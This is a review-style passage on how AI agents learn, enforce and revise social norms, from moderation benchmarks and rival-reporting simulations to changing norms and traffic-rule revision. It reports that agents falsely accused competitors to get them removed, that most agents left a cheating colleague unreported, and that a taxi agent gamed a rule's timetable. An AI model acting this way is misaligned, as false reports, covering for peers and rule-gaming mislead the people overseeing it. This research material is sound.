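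A robot would have to judge what it sees as well as what it reads. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and on four-panel comic strips of the same stories. There were six stories for each of five norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. In two of the six, someone obeys the norm, with or without praise. In the other four, someone breaks it and meets with no reaction, gentle advice, a scolding, or a scolding that extends to bystanders who had failed to object. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

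Average accuracy was 95% for text and 84% for comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% for text and 92.5% for comics. The models had the most trouble with the version in which bystanders are also scolded, with a median accuracy of 75% over text and images. This matters to a norm learner because a bystander scolded for staying silent may seem to have broken some other rule. In the comics, the models also did poorly when somebody praised obedience, perhaps because praise is hard to recognise in a drawing.

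### Rules as communities apply them

Moderators' decisions on Reddit, where communities write their own rules, are a harder test. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collects 13,371 comments that moderators publicly said broke a rule, and pairs each with a comment from the same discussion that drew no moderator reply. A model receives the community's rules and must identify which one a comment broke or answer that there was no violation.

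GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, scored 57.6% with the full context, compared with 50% for always answering "no violation". It named the right rule for 42.6% of the violations and cleared 72.7% of the compliant comments. It was more accurate on civility rules (69%) than on rules against low-effort comments (43%), which depend more on local standards.

In one example from a forum about Santa Monica, a commenter insulted a businessman and suggested that another user must work for him. The moderators applied a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect. Its answer is reasonable, but a learner that relied on it would attribute the sanction to the wrong norm.

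False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where violations are rarer than in the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments break a rule. At its measured rates, GPT-5.2 would identify the right rule for about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 260 of the other 950. The true number of false alarms may be lower, because Kachwala and colleagues treat a comment as compliant if no moderator replied to it, and moderators miss some violations.

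Past decisions can show how a community interprets its rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, on six large communities from the same collection. With only the written rules, Jev identified the right rule for 37.1% of violations. With the five most similar earlier comments and the moderators' decisions on them added, this rose to 62.3%, while the share of compliant comments it cleared barely changed. The gain across the whole test set was smaller, from 35.3% to 43.9%, and a second model, Laya, gained little in either test. Still, Jev's results suggest that a newcomer can learn things from a record of sanctions that the written rule leaves out.

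*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) found a related weakness in models that moderate images. The models could partly identify the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into a justified decision.

### Flags and missing reports

An automatic flag is only an accusation. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020), in *Norm violation in online communities*, followed 19,872 comments that a bot had flagged as abusive on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Moderators had deleted 28% of them, and commenters had withdrawn another 9%, which the study also counts as a punishment. Another 18% were still on the site, and 45% had disappeared for unknown reasons, so between 37% and 82% of the flags led to a punishment. A learner that treated every flag as a confirmed violation would count at least some comments that the community had tolerated as violations.

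Other violations go unreported. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put AI agents in teams with a cheating colleague and found that only about 30% mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Telling them to expect an auditor made little difference. Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. The same offence could therefore look strictly policed in one group and permitted in another just because the groups contain different models.

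One response is to pay agents to watch each other. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016) designed a scheme that pays them in tokens, funded by fees for using the system. The scheme does not rely on fines because an offender may be able to leave and return under a new identity. Agents in a competition have another reason to report each other, whether or not the report is true.

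### Agents that report their competitors

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies what happens in three simulations when language-model agents can get their rivals removed. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for votes from simulated users. In the second, chatbots compete in pairs to give the answer that users prefer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, where overfishing can collapse the stock.

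All the agents know the norms, which are adapted from real policies such as Meta's advertising standards. In any of the 15 rounds, an agent can report others and give a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, any report removes its target immediately, and the target earns nothing from then on.

Half the agents in each run were designed to misbehave. Some had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were told to win at all costs, and some versions of these instructions also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system. The other half of the agents had comparable training or instructions for good behaviour.

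Ye and Steinhardt used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which reports were true. It read each agent's last three rounds, including the agent's written reasoning. They compared its verdicts on individual agents with those of a more expensive judge that used GPT-5.4.

| Simulation | Agreement between the judges | Agents cleared by the cheaper judge that the costlier one called violators |
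|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88.8% | 83 of 621 (13%) |
| Chatbots | 80.8% | 110 of 389 (28%) |
| Fishing | 81.5% | 81 of 218 (37%) |

The cheaper judge missed real violations more often than it flagged false ones, so the published violation rates are probably too low. Some reports counted as false were probably true for the same reason, especially in the fishing simulation, so the published figures may overstate how often agents lied and how many innocent agents lost their place.

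False reports made the simple mechanism nearly useless in two of the simulations. When the misbehaving agents were those trained on unrelated bad material, compliant agents disappeared from the marketing and chatbot simulations almost as fast as violators. In the fishing simulation, these agents mostly made accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was because overfishing by a rival reduces everyone's catch, which gave the agents a reason to report real offenders. Agents instructed to win at all costs made many more false reports in the fishing simulation, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

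### A reliability score for each accuser

The obvious improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model as the checker, because a large one would take too much computation at scale. They gave it the norms, the target's recent actions and the accuser's reason, but not the target's private reasoning. Checking every report still takes a lot of computation, and an accuser whose report is rejected can file another. Removing accusers whose reports are rejected would stop this, but it would punish honest mistakes as severely as lies.

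Their best all-round mechanism, EscRepVote, instead gives each accuser a reliability score based on its whole record:

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld, and *f* is the number that it has rejected. The first rejection adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The constants 2 and 3 give a newcomer a score of 2/3, or about 0.67. The mechanism uses the score as follows:

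1. When an agent files a report, the mechanism adds the agent's score to a suspicion total for the target.
2. If the total reaches 0.67, the checker examines the target. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough.
3. If the checker finds a clear violation, the mechanism removes the target. Otherwise the target stays.
4. The mechanism updates the record of every agent that contributed to the total, then resets the total to zero.

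A high score triggers an examination of the report, but it doesn't determine whether the target is guilty. An agent that files a false report loses influence over later checks but stays in the simulation.

Suppose two accusers have each filed nine reports. The checker upheld eight of accuser A's and rejected one, and it upheld five of accuser B's and rejected four. The table shows their scores under EscRepVote and two simpler formulas.

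| How the formula counts rejections | Accuser A | Accuser B |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts once | 10/12 = 0.83 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Each counts three times | 10/14 = 0.71 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| They count 3, 6, 9 and 12 (EscRepVote) | 10/14 = 0.71 | 7/38 = 0.18 |

Under EscRepVote, accuser A can still trigger a check alone, but agents with B's score would need four reports. B could apparently file all four itself by reporting the same target in four successive rounds, so a bad record slows a persistent accuser but doesn't immediately stop it.

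EscRepVote's escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among true ones. If each rejection counted once, an agent filing 300 reports could make 100 false ones and still keep its score at 0.67 or above. If each rejection counted three times, it could make 42. Under EscRepVote, it could make only nine. These figures assume that the checker never makes mistakes.

The same arithmetic penalises honest accusers who report often. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.54 after 200, because ten rejections count for far more than twice as much as five. Even a small constant error rate eventually brings the score close to zero. This probably mattered little in 15 rounds, but on a permanent platform the most active honest accusers would gradually lose influence. Letting old rejections expire would prevent this, but would also let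 dishonest accusers regain influence.

If a newcomer's first report fails, its score drops to 0.33, and it needs six upheld reports to get back to 0.67. Until then, its reports lead to a check only if it repeats them or other agents report the same target. The score also depends on agents keeping the same identity, which Alechina and colleagues do not assume. If accuser B could leave and return as a newcomer, its score would rise from 0.18 to 0.67.

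### How well the score worked

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each mechanism removed. Their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as the simple one at the same share of violators removed.

They also combined the two rates into a single number, based on the area under the curve when one is plotted against the other. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The first three columns of figures are for misbehaving agents trained on unrelated bad material. The last column gives each mechanism's worst result across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of misbehaving agent.

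| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove accusers whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score, each rejection counts once | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

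EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its performance never fell close to random. In eight of them, it also needed less checking than the mechanism that examines every report. Removing unsuccessful accusers worked better when agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system, because those agents filed many false reports, which exposed them. But it did worse than random removal with the trained agents in the chatbot simulation.

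The individual figures are not very precise. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the marketing simulation in the main experiment, which used eight repetitions, but 3.40 at the same settings in a separate experiment with four. The combined number also doesn't show how many violators are left. A mechanism that removed 20% of violators and 5% of compliant agents, always at a ratio of four to one, would score 4. One that removed 80% and 40%, always at a ratio of two to one, would score only 2, although it would have removed many more violators.

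Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to mislead the checker, which they did not test. If the agent succeeded, its false reports would raise its score.

### What a newcomer would learn from false accusations

These simulations test how norms are enforced when every agent already knows them, so their relevance to norm identification is an inference. Suppose a newcomer joined the marketing simulation, where some misbehaving agents reported others for selling similar products, without being told the norms. If the platform acted on every report, the newcomer might notice that sellers of similar products kept being removed and infer a rule against competing with an established seller, which no agent in the simulation holds. Agents see who has been removed but not who reported them, so a wrongful removal looks the same as a deserved one.

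Cranefield and colleagues' odds model includes a fixed chance of stray punishment, but this gives only limited protection against false accusations because the model assumes that stray punishments are equally likely after any step. Agents that falsely accuse competitors repeatedly target the same kinds of behaviour. With the values used in the experiments, two accusations against the same harmless act multiply the odds of a norm against it by about 9,600. Seeing other agents do the same thing without punishment would lower the odds again, but a dishonest accuser may leave few such agents to observe.

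A learner could instead give less weight to accusers with poor records. As a rough illustration, we can treat accuser A's score of 0.71 and B's score of 0.18 as the probability that each is honest. We can also assume that an honest accuser objects to 98% of violations and 1% of harmless acts, while a dishonest one objects to half of each. An accusation from A then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 5.6, and one from B by about 1.4.

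However, EscRepVote's scores come from a checker with access to the norms, and a newcomer has no such checker. To decide whether an accusation is false, the newcomer has to know the rule it is trying to learn. It would have to estimate the rules and the accusers' honesty together, using clues such as whether an accuser objects to things nobody else minds, or mainly accuses agents whose removal would benefit it. Agreement between accusers would also help, but only if they had reached their views independently, and in the marketing simulation misbehaving agents occasionally asked others to report a third party.

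## When the norms themselves change

Most of the learners described so far assume that a rule stays the same while they collect evidence about it. But the rule may change in the meantime, so last year's behaviour may reflect a rule that no longer exists. Some changes follow a pattern that a newcomer could learn, as when a ban applies only at night. Others follow no timetable, as when people gradually stop enforcing a ban.

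### Rules that take turns

Huang and colleagues give a formal definition of norms that change in a fixed pattern. Their dynamic normative system has four parts:

- a set of normative states, each standing for one version of the rules
- a function that lists which combinations of actions the rules disallow, given the state of the world and the normative state
- a function that picks the next normative state, given the current one and what has happened in the world
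- a starting normative state

A static system is the special case with only one normative state.

A static system has only one state, so it cannot achieve some ordinary goals. In the earlier example, two customers keep placing orders with one supplier, who can serve only one of them at a time. Huang and colleagues want the supplier always to be able to serve a waiting customer eventually, and to do so. When both customers are waiting, a static system can either forbid serving one of them or allow serving either. If it forbids serving one, the ban applies every time, and that customer never gets anything. If it allows either, the supplier can serve the same customer for ever without breaking a rule. A dynamic system avoids this by storing whose turn it is, either with a counter that advances each round or with a queue.

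This flexibility makes the designer's job harder. Deciding whether any static system can achieve a given objective is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For dynamic systems the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Can a newcomer tell which rules are in force?

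Huang and colleagues also consider a newcomer that has a list of possible normative systems and sees only part of what happens. They ask whether the newcomer is certain to work out which system is in force, whatever it does, and if not, whether it could do so by choosing the right actions.

In their example, the newcomer is a customer who can see only who else is waiting for the same supplier. The supplier uses either a fixed rotation or a first-come, first-served queue. If all the customers reorder as soon as they receive their goods, both systems serve them in the same order, and the newcomer never finds out which one the supplier uses. If the newcomer can cancel its order and place a new one, it can tell them apart, because a queue would then serve it after customers it used to be ahead of, while a rotation would keep its old place. The designer can also make this test unnecessary by using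 a rotation that skips every second customer, which looks different from a queue whatever the newcomer does.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether recognition is certain. Checking whether clever moves would be enough is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The stronger guarantee is easier to check because a program can compare systems two at a time. To disprove the guarantee, it only has to find two endless histories that look the same to the newcomer, one from the real system and one from a rival. To check whether clever moves would be enough, a program has to track every state of the world that fits the newcomer's observations so far, and the number of possible sets of such states grows exponentially. Even the easier check can be slow, because its running time depends on the number of states, and a short list of facts can produce millions of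 states.

These results apply to norms that nobody can break. Huang and colleagues suggest attaching costs to disallowed actions instead of ruling them out, but leave this to future work. The norms also change in a fixed pattern that is already on the newcomer's list. In a real park, a newcomer may see violations, and the rule may change in a way that nobody listed.

### Why long experience makes a learner late

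A probabilistic learner can allow for violations, but it may still be slow to notice a change. Suppose people comply 90% of the time if a norm holds, and behave the same way by chance 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each time they comply, the odds that the norm holds are multiplied by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and each violation multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5).

This is easier to follow using the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. Even odds have a log-odds of zero. Each act of compliance adds 0.59 and each violation subtracts 1.61. An observation therefore adds 0.37 on average while the norm holds (0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61) and subtracts 0.51 on average after it lapses.

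A learner that starts at even odds and makes 50 observations under the norm reaches a log-odds of about 18.4. If the norm then lapses, the learner needs about 36 more observations (18.4 / 0.51) to return to even odds. After 500 observations under the norm, it needs about 360.

The delay grows because the calculation compares only two hypotheses, that the norm has always held and that it has never held. After a lapse both are false, but the long record of obedience still favours the norm. After 500 observations, the learner's odds in favour of the norm are about 10⁸⁰ to 1. Suppose the park then posts a notice that the ban has ended, and such a notice is a thousand times more likely if the ban has ended than if it hasn't. The odds would fall only to 10⁷⁷ to 1.

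A simple remedy is to multiply the log-odds by 0.95 before each update, so that older observations count for less. The log-odds then level off at about 7.4, or odds of about 1,600 to 1. The table shows the average delay before the odds return to even, both when an existing norm lapses and when a new one appears.

| Change | Full memory, after 50 observations | Full memory, after 500 | Log-odds multiplied by 0.95, after either |
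|---|---|---|---|
| A norm lapses | 36 | 360 | 10 or 11 |
| A norm appears | 69 | 690 | 16 or 17 |

Learners take longer to notice a new norm than the lapse of an old one, because the average observation is weaker evidence when a norm is in force than when there is none. The delay in noticing a new norm may also be more serious, since the learner may break the norm in the meantime, whereas a learner that misses a lapse only keeps following a rule that no longer applies.

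Forgetting makes the learner easier to mislead. Once the log-odds have levelled off, four violations in a row bring them back to almost exactly zero, and a fifth makes the learner reject a norm that is still in force. A learner with full memory and 500 observations would need 115 in a row. If violations are independent, five in a row are rare while the norm is in force, but looser clusters can have the same effect, and the forgetful learner would wrongly reject the norm about 0.2% of the time overall. Real violations are often not independent, and five friends crossing a lawn together would be enough to make the learner reject a norm against walking on it.

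### How quickly to forget

The figure of 0.95 is arbitrary. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best rule for a learner that knows how often changes happen. (Their paper is about perception, and "normative" in its title means "optimal".) If *H* is the chance of a switch between one observation and the next, and *p* is the current probability of the norm, the learner replaces *p* with

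(1 − *H*) × *p* + *H* × (1 − *p*)

and then applies the new evidence as usual. With *H* at 0.01, the odds can never be higher than 99 to 1 before a new observation, however strong the earlier evidence. When the learner is unsure, this works much like multiplying the log-odds by a constant. When it is confident, it works more like a ceiling.

In the illustration, suppose the learner has just seen a long run of compliance. It rejects the norm after four violations in a row if it expects a switch once in 1,000 observations, and after three if it expects a switch once in 100. A learner that expects frequent changes notices sooner that a norm has lapsed, but is also more likely to mistake a run of violations for a lapsed norm. Glaze and colleagues found that this trade-off becomes less severe as each observation becomes more informative.

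They also tested whether people adjust to different rates of change. In one task, 48 participants saw a star on a screen and chose which of two triangles had produced it. The source sometimes switched, and the researchers varied the switching rate between blocks of trials without telling participants. The rates implied by participants' choices correlated at 0.72 with the true rates, so people did adjust, though imperfectly. However, even in the steadiest blocks, the source switched about once every 20 trials. Most norms change far less often, which gives a newcomer few chances to learn the rate.

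A long memory can also be an advantage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing a task and respecting a rule of conduct. In the first environment, people always reward it for respecting the rule. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only completing the task. The agent learns what to do rather than what the rule is, but the arithmetic is similar.

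| Agent's memory | Experiences with people | Training experiences before it breaks the rule at least half the time | Training experiences before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves 10% towards the latest outcome | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Moves 10% towards the latest outcome | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

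In this case the slow change is protective, because people still want the agent to follow the rule and the training environment is misleading. But the protection is only partial, since after 1,000 experiences with people, the agent still has an even chance of violating the rule within about 37 training experiences.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that neither kind of memory is better in every environment. An agent that forgets can follow real changes, but it never stabilizes when people reward each action part of the time. With either kind of memory, an agent needs other evidence to tell whether new experience reflects a change in the rule or just a different place with different rewards.

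### A lapse or a spell of offending?

The illustration treats all violations alike, but a violation that draws a scolding suggests that the norm still holds. Suppose people scold half of all violations while the norm holds and only 1% after it lapses. An ignored violation then cuts the odds that the norm still holds to about a tenth of what they were, while a scolded one multiplies them by ten. Five violations in a row would no longer make the forgetful learner reject the norm if two of them drew scoldings.

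Sanctions shorten the delay much less for a learner with full memory. After 500 observations, it would need about 320 more to notice that a norm had lapsed, compared with 360 without sanctions, because the earlier scoldings had also strengthened its belief in the norm. Scoldings may also stop only because the people who usually object are away. The simulated agents that dropped norms when sanctions stopped could not distinguish this from a lapsed norm.

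Who commits the violations also matters. Five violations by five unconnected people cut the odds to about one three-thousandth. If one person commits all five, they may show only that this person ignores the rule. Counting them as a single violation would cut the odds to a fifth. That is probably too cautious, since a persistent offender whom nobody stops is some evidence of a lapse, but it is more accurate than counting five independent cases. The same applies to a group of friends who copy each other.

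If the violations all happen in one place or at one time of day, the norm may have an exception, or may have lapsed only in that context. A learner can keep separate odds for each context, as Brennan and colleagues' agent keeps separate counts for each situation. Crossings on one lawn then don't weaken a rule about another, but the learner has less evidence about each. With ten equally busy lawns, collecting a given number of observations about one lawn would take ten times as long as collecting that many across all ten.

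With an announcement, the learner can avoid waiting, as long as it treats the announcement as a reason to start again rather than as one more observation. The notice in the park had almost no effect because the learner weighed it against 500 acts of obedience to the old rule. Those acts are no longer relevant if the learner trusts the notice. Even without that trust, it can start again with more modest odds and see what people do next.

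Courts sometimes have to decide whether a rule has lapsed without an announcement. The legal idea of desuetude is that a law can lose its force through long disuse. In a 1992 opinion for West Virginia's highest court, Justice Neely set out three conditions for a criminal statute to lapse in this way:

1. It prohibits only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them, not acts that are wrong in themselves.
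2. People have openly and widely violated it for a long time.
3. The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court applied this test to a law that stopped crime victims from seeking compensation instead of a prosecution, and held this part of the law void.

The conditions are also useful to a norm learner. Widespread violation alone could be a crime wave, and a lack of punishment alone could mean that nobody broke the norm, so the test requires both. Violations must also be open, because a hidden one shows little about whether anybody would object. The first condition suggests that a learner should expect some norms to lapse more readily than others. An arbitrary rule about shirt colours is more likely to lapse than a rule against assault, so the learner could use a higher *H* for the shirt rule.

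A law can also lapse in one place and survive elsewhere. In *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals stopped the trial of a man who had run a pawnshop, because the statute he was charged under had fallen into desuetude in Fayette County. A learner that pooled observations from the whole state could have missed this.

In Scotland, a law lapses through disuse only if a contrary practice has become so established that it amounts to a rule of its own. This stricter test guards against mistaking a period without enforcement for a repeal. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on birth control, partly because the state had left it unenforced for so long. Connecticut enforced the ban soon afterwards, so a learner that had concluded the ban had lapsed would have been wrong.

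### Adapting without starting again

A learner that starts again whenever a norm changes loses what it knew about the norms that stayed the same. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews methods that avoid this. Some keep watching and update their list of norms. Others adapt solutions from similar past cases. Others create and refine norms while the system runs, which changes the rules themselves as well as a learner's beliefs about them. The review also includes Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian method, because its confidence in a norm can go up or down. It can, but without some form of forgetting, the method has the same growing delay as the learner in the illustration.

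The thesis also presents its own system, π-NoCCHIO, and tests it on a simulated taxi. During training, software representing the taxi company and the police debates whether each norm applies in the current situation. The ban on speeding, for example, has an exception for a taxi that is running late with a passenger in the evening. The taxi learns to predict both its reward and its future violations. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

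A human operator can override the debate by marking a norm as on or off. The taxi receives this mark as part of its input and is trained with random overrides, so it can respond to later ones without further learning. In the test, the program kept the speeding ban in force, with a probability of 10%, in situations where the exception would have lifted it. According to the thesis, the taxi's behaviour showed that it had learned to obey the ban in these cases.

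This experiment tests announced changes to a norm the taxi learned in training. The taxi never had to detect a change from other drivers' behaviour, and the overrides switched the ban on but never off. The operator also cannot add or rewrite a norm after training, because the taxi would not have learned how to respond to it. The system is therefore closer to Huang and colleagues' dynamic systems, where every version of the rules exists in advance, than to a community whose norms drift.

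In another version of the test, predictable changes had a side effect. When waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi delayed its pickup until the evening, when the exception would let it drive fast. It broke no rule, but it had learned to exploit the timetable. The thesis calls this "norm avoidance" and treats it as a separate problem.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses a method for detecting sudden changes. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero, so a long period of good behaviour cannot delay the alarm. In simulations with hostile agents, it detected violations after a median of 71 steps. However, the system's designers state the norms in advance. An alarm therefore means that behaviour has departed from those norms, and somebody still has to decide whether they are out of date.

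Language models can store norms as written notes, which makes a single norm easier to revise than it would be in a trained network. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) compares agents that adapt at every turn of a conversation with agents that revise their notes after each session. Adapting at every turn gave better results at first, while revising between sessions led to more improvement over time. The study compares the notes with one set of true norms for each culture and setting, so it measures how well agents learn norms rather than whether they notice when norms change.

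The hidden rules in the simulated café don't change either, and Li and colleagues note that real communities may have changing norms, which their test leaves out. Current models would probably find such changes difficult, since a lapsed rule would look much like the imaginary one that GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing in while other agents broke it unpunished. Switching off the café's rule halfway through a run, without telling the model, would show how many unpunished violations it takes before a model gives up a rule that used to be real.

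## Rewriting a traffic rule from recorded journeys

The authority that wrote a rule can use violations to find out whether the rule works. If drivers break a speed limit and cause no trouble, the limit may be too low. If drivers who obey it still pollute the air or hold up traffic, the authority may need a different rule. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for norm revision called DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision), which changes rules automatically using records of past journeys. Nobody has to infer which rule holds, because the system announces its rules to every driver who enters.

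DDNR suits systems whose goals cannot be written as rules. An authority may want no collisions, but it can't sensibly order a driver not to collide, since collisions also depend on other drivers and the weather. It has to regulate something drivers control, such as speed, and use data to find out which speeds are associated with bad outcomes. DDNR needs no information about drivers' motives, and they can still break the rule.

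### A prohibition with a start and an end

DDNR revises conditional prohibitions. Each consists of a condition that brings the prohibition into force, a forbidden state, and a deadline that ends the prohibition. In the paper's example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The notation is (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7), where ∧ means "and" and sp70 means "faster than 70 km/h".

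A journey's record has ten states, one per kilometre, each giving the type of vehicle and its highest speed in that kilometre. A journey violates the rule if the condition holds at some point and the forbidden state occurs then or later, before the deadline. A car doing 80 km/h in kilometre 6 therefore breaks the rule, but a car doing 80 in kilometre 7 does not, and a truck cannot break it at all. A car that speeds in five kilometres counts the same as one that speeds once.

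### Four kinds of journey

Each journey has two labels. An evaluator outside the method, either a person or a program, labels it good or bad according to its effect on the system's goals. The second label is whether the journey complies with the rule or violates it. The paper's names for the four combinations come from statistics.

| | Complies with the rule | Violates the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good journey | True positive | False negative: harmless but forbidden |
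| Bad journey | False positive: harmful but allowed | True negative |

Here "positive" means a good journey, and the rule tests for good journeys, so a false positive is a harmful journey that passes the test. An innocent driver caught by a speed camera would be a false negative, although in everyday use this is called a false positive.

A harmless violation suggests that the rule is too strict, and a harmful journey that complies suggests that it is too weak. The other two combinations are reasons to leave the rule alone. A rule's accuracy is the share of journeys it classifies correctly:

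accuracy = (good journeys allowed + bad journeys forbidden) / all journeys

### Weakening, strengthening and altering

A weakened rule forbids only some of what it forbade before, while a strengthened rule forbids all of that and more. DDNR can weaken or strengthen a rule by changing any of its three parts.

| Part of the rule | A weaker version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: cars, from kilometre 2 | Cars, from kilometre 3 | Cars and trucks, from kilometre 2 |
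| Forbidden state: above 70 km/h | Above 90 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
| Deadline: kilometre 7 | Kilometre 5 | Kilometre 9 |

An alteration can mix the two, for example by raising the limit but applying it for longer. DDNR searches for a better rule as follows:

1. It sorts the recorded journeys into those that violate the current rule and those that comply.
2. To weaken the rule, it takes facts from the violating journeys, such as how fast the offenders drove, and uses them to narrow the condition or forbidden state or to bring the deadline forward. To strengthen the rule, it takes facts from the compliant journeys and does the reverse. To alter the rule, it does both.
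3. It combines the new versions of the three parts into candidate rules.
4. It calculates the accuracy of each candidate and picks the highest, keeping the original rule if no candidate beats it.

Suppose the authority has recorded eight cars under the original rule. The table gives their speeds in kilometres 4 and 8; the cars drove slowly everywhere else. The last four columns show how each journey is classified under each version of the rule.

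| Car | Speed in km 4 | Speed in km 8 | Effect | Original: 70 until km 7 | Weakened: 90 until km 7 | Strengthened: 70 until km 9 | Altered: 90 until km 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 68 | good | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | 68 | 85 | good | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | good | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 4 | 85 | 85 | good | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
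| 5 | 110 | 80 | bad | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 6 | 65 | 120 | bad | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 7 | 60 | 105 | bad | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | bad | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| **Correct** | | | | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The original rule misclassifies four journeys. Cars 3 and 4 broke it but did no harm, while cars 6 and 7 obeyed it but did harm by speeding after it stopped applying. Weakening the rule can permit the journeys of cars 3 and 4 but cannot forbid those of cars 6 and 7. Strengthening it forbids those two journeys, but also forbids car 2's harmless one. Only an alteration corrects all four mistakes.

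Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. That may be reasonable when the harm is slightly more exhaust, but few authorities would accept one more crash in exchange for one fewer unnecessary fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues allow for other measures and use accuracy because they make no claim about how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Why a perfect rule is hard to find

Sometimes no rule can allow every good journey and forbid every bad one. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* gives the example of a good journey through three states in order and a bad one that differs only in repeating the first state. A conditional prohibition depends on which states come after which and cannot count repetitions, so it must either allow both journeys or forbid both.

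Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete. A program can easily check a proposed rule by reading through each journey once, but there can be too many possible rules to check them all. For each distinct state in the records, a rule specifies whether that state brings the rule into force, whether it is forbidden, and whether it ends the rule. Twenty distinct states allow more than a billion billion possible rules.

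A problem with many possibilities can still be easy if there is a shortcut. The proof shows that a shortcut for this problem would also solve 3-SAT, a well-known kind of puzzle. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of requirements, each offering three options, such as "switch A on, or B off, or D on". The player has to set the switches so that at least one option in every requirement is met.

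The proof turns any such puzzle into a set of labelled journeys. Every switch becomes two landmarks, "on" and "off". A few simple journeys ensure that the rule takes effect at a place called Start and forbids reaching a place called Finish. The only remaining choice is which landmarks end the rule.

- A good journey runs from Start past both of a switch's landmarks to Finish. To allow it, at least one of the two must end the rule.
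- A bad journey runs from Start past "off" to Finish, then from Start past "on" to Finish. To forbid it, at least one of the two must not end the rule. Exactly one landmark therefore does, and that is the switch's setting.
- Each requirement becomes a good journey from Start past its three landmarks to Finish. To allow it, at least one of them must end the rule, so the requirement gets one of its options.

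A rule that classifies every journey correctly therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving all such puzzles, so nobody knows one for finding perfect rules either. Finding the smallest change that makes an existing rule perfect is just as hard, because allowing changes of any size makes this a search for any perfect rule.

DDNR avoids the problem by searching for a better rule instead of a perfect one. In the experiments, it considered only the eight nearest speeds or kilometre marks when it revised a part of the rule, which capped the number of possible additions at 1,024. As a result, it can miss a good rule that is far from the current one. For example, if the limit is 10 km/h and harm starts at 40, the eight nearest speeds might go no higher than 24. Repeated revision could in principle reach 40 in stages, but it brought no further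 improvement in the experiments.

### A hundred simulated motorways

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a ten-kilometre motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO. They ran 100 simulations, each with a different, randomly chosen speed rule, and recorded 1,500 vehicles in each. Cars and trucks were equally common. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed the rule, and the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could.

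A journey was labelled good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h. DDNR received only the resulting labels and no information about emissions or travel time.

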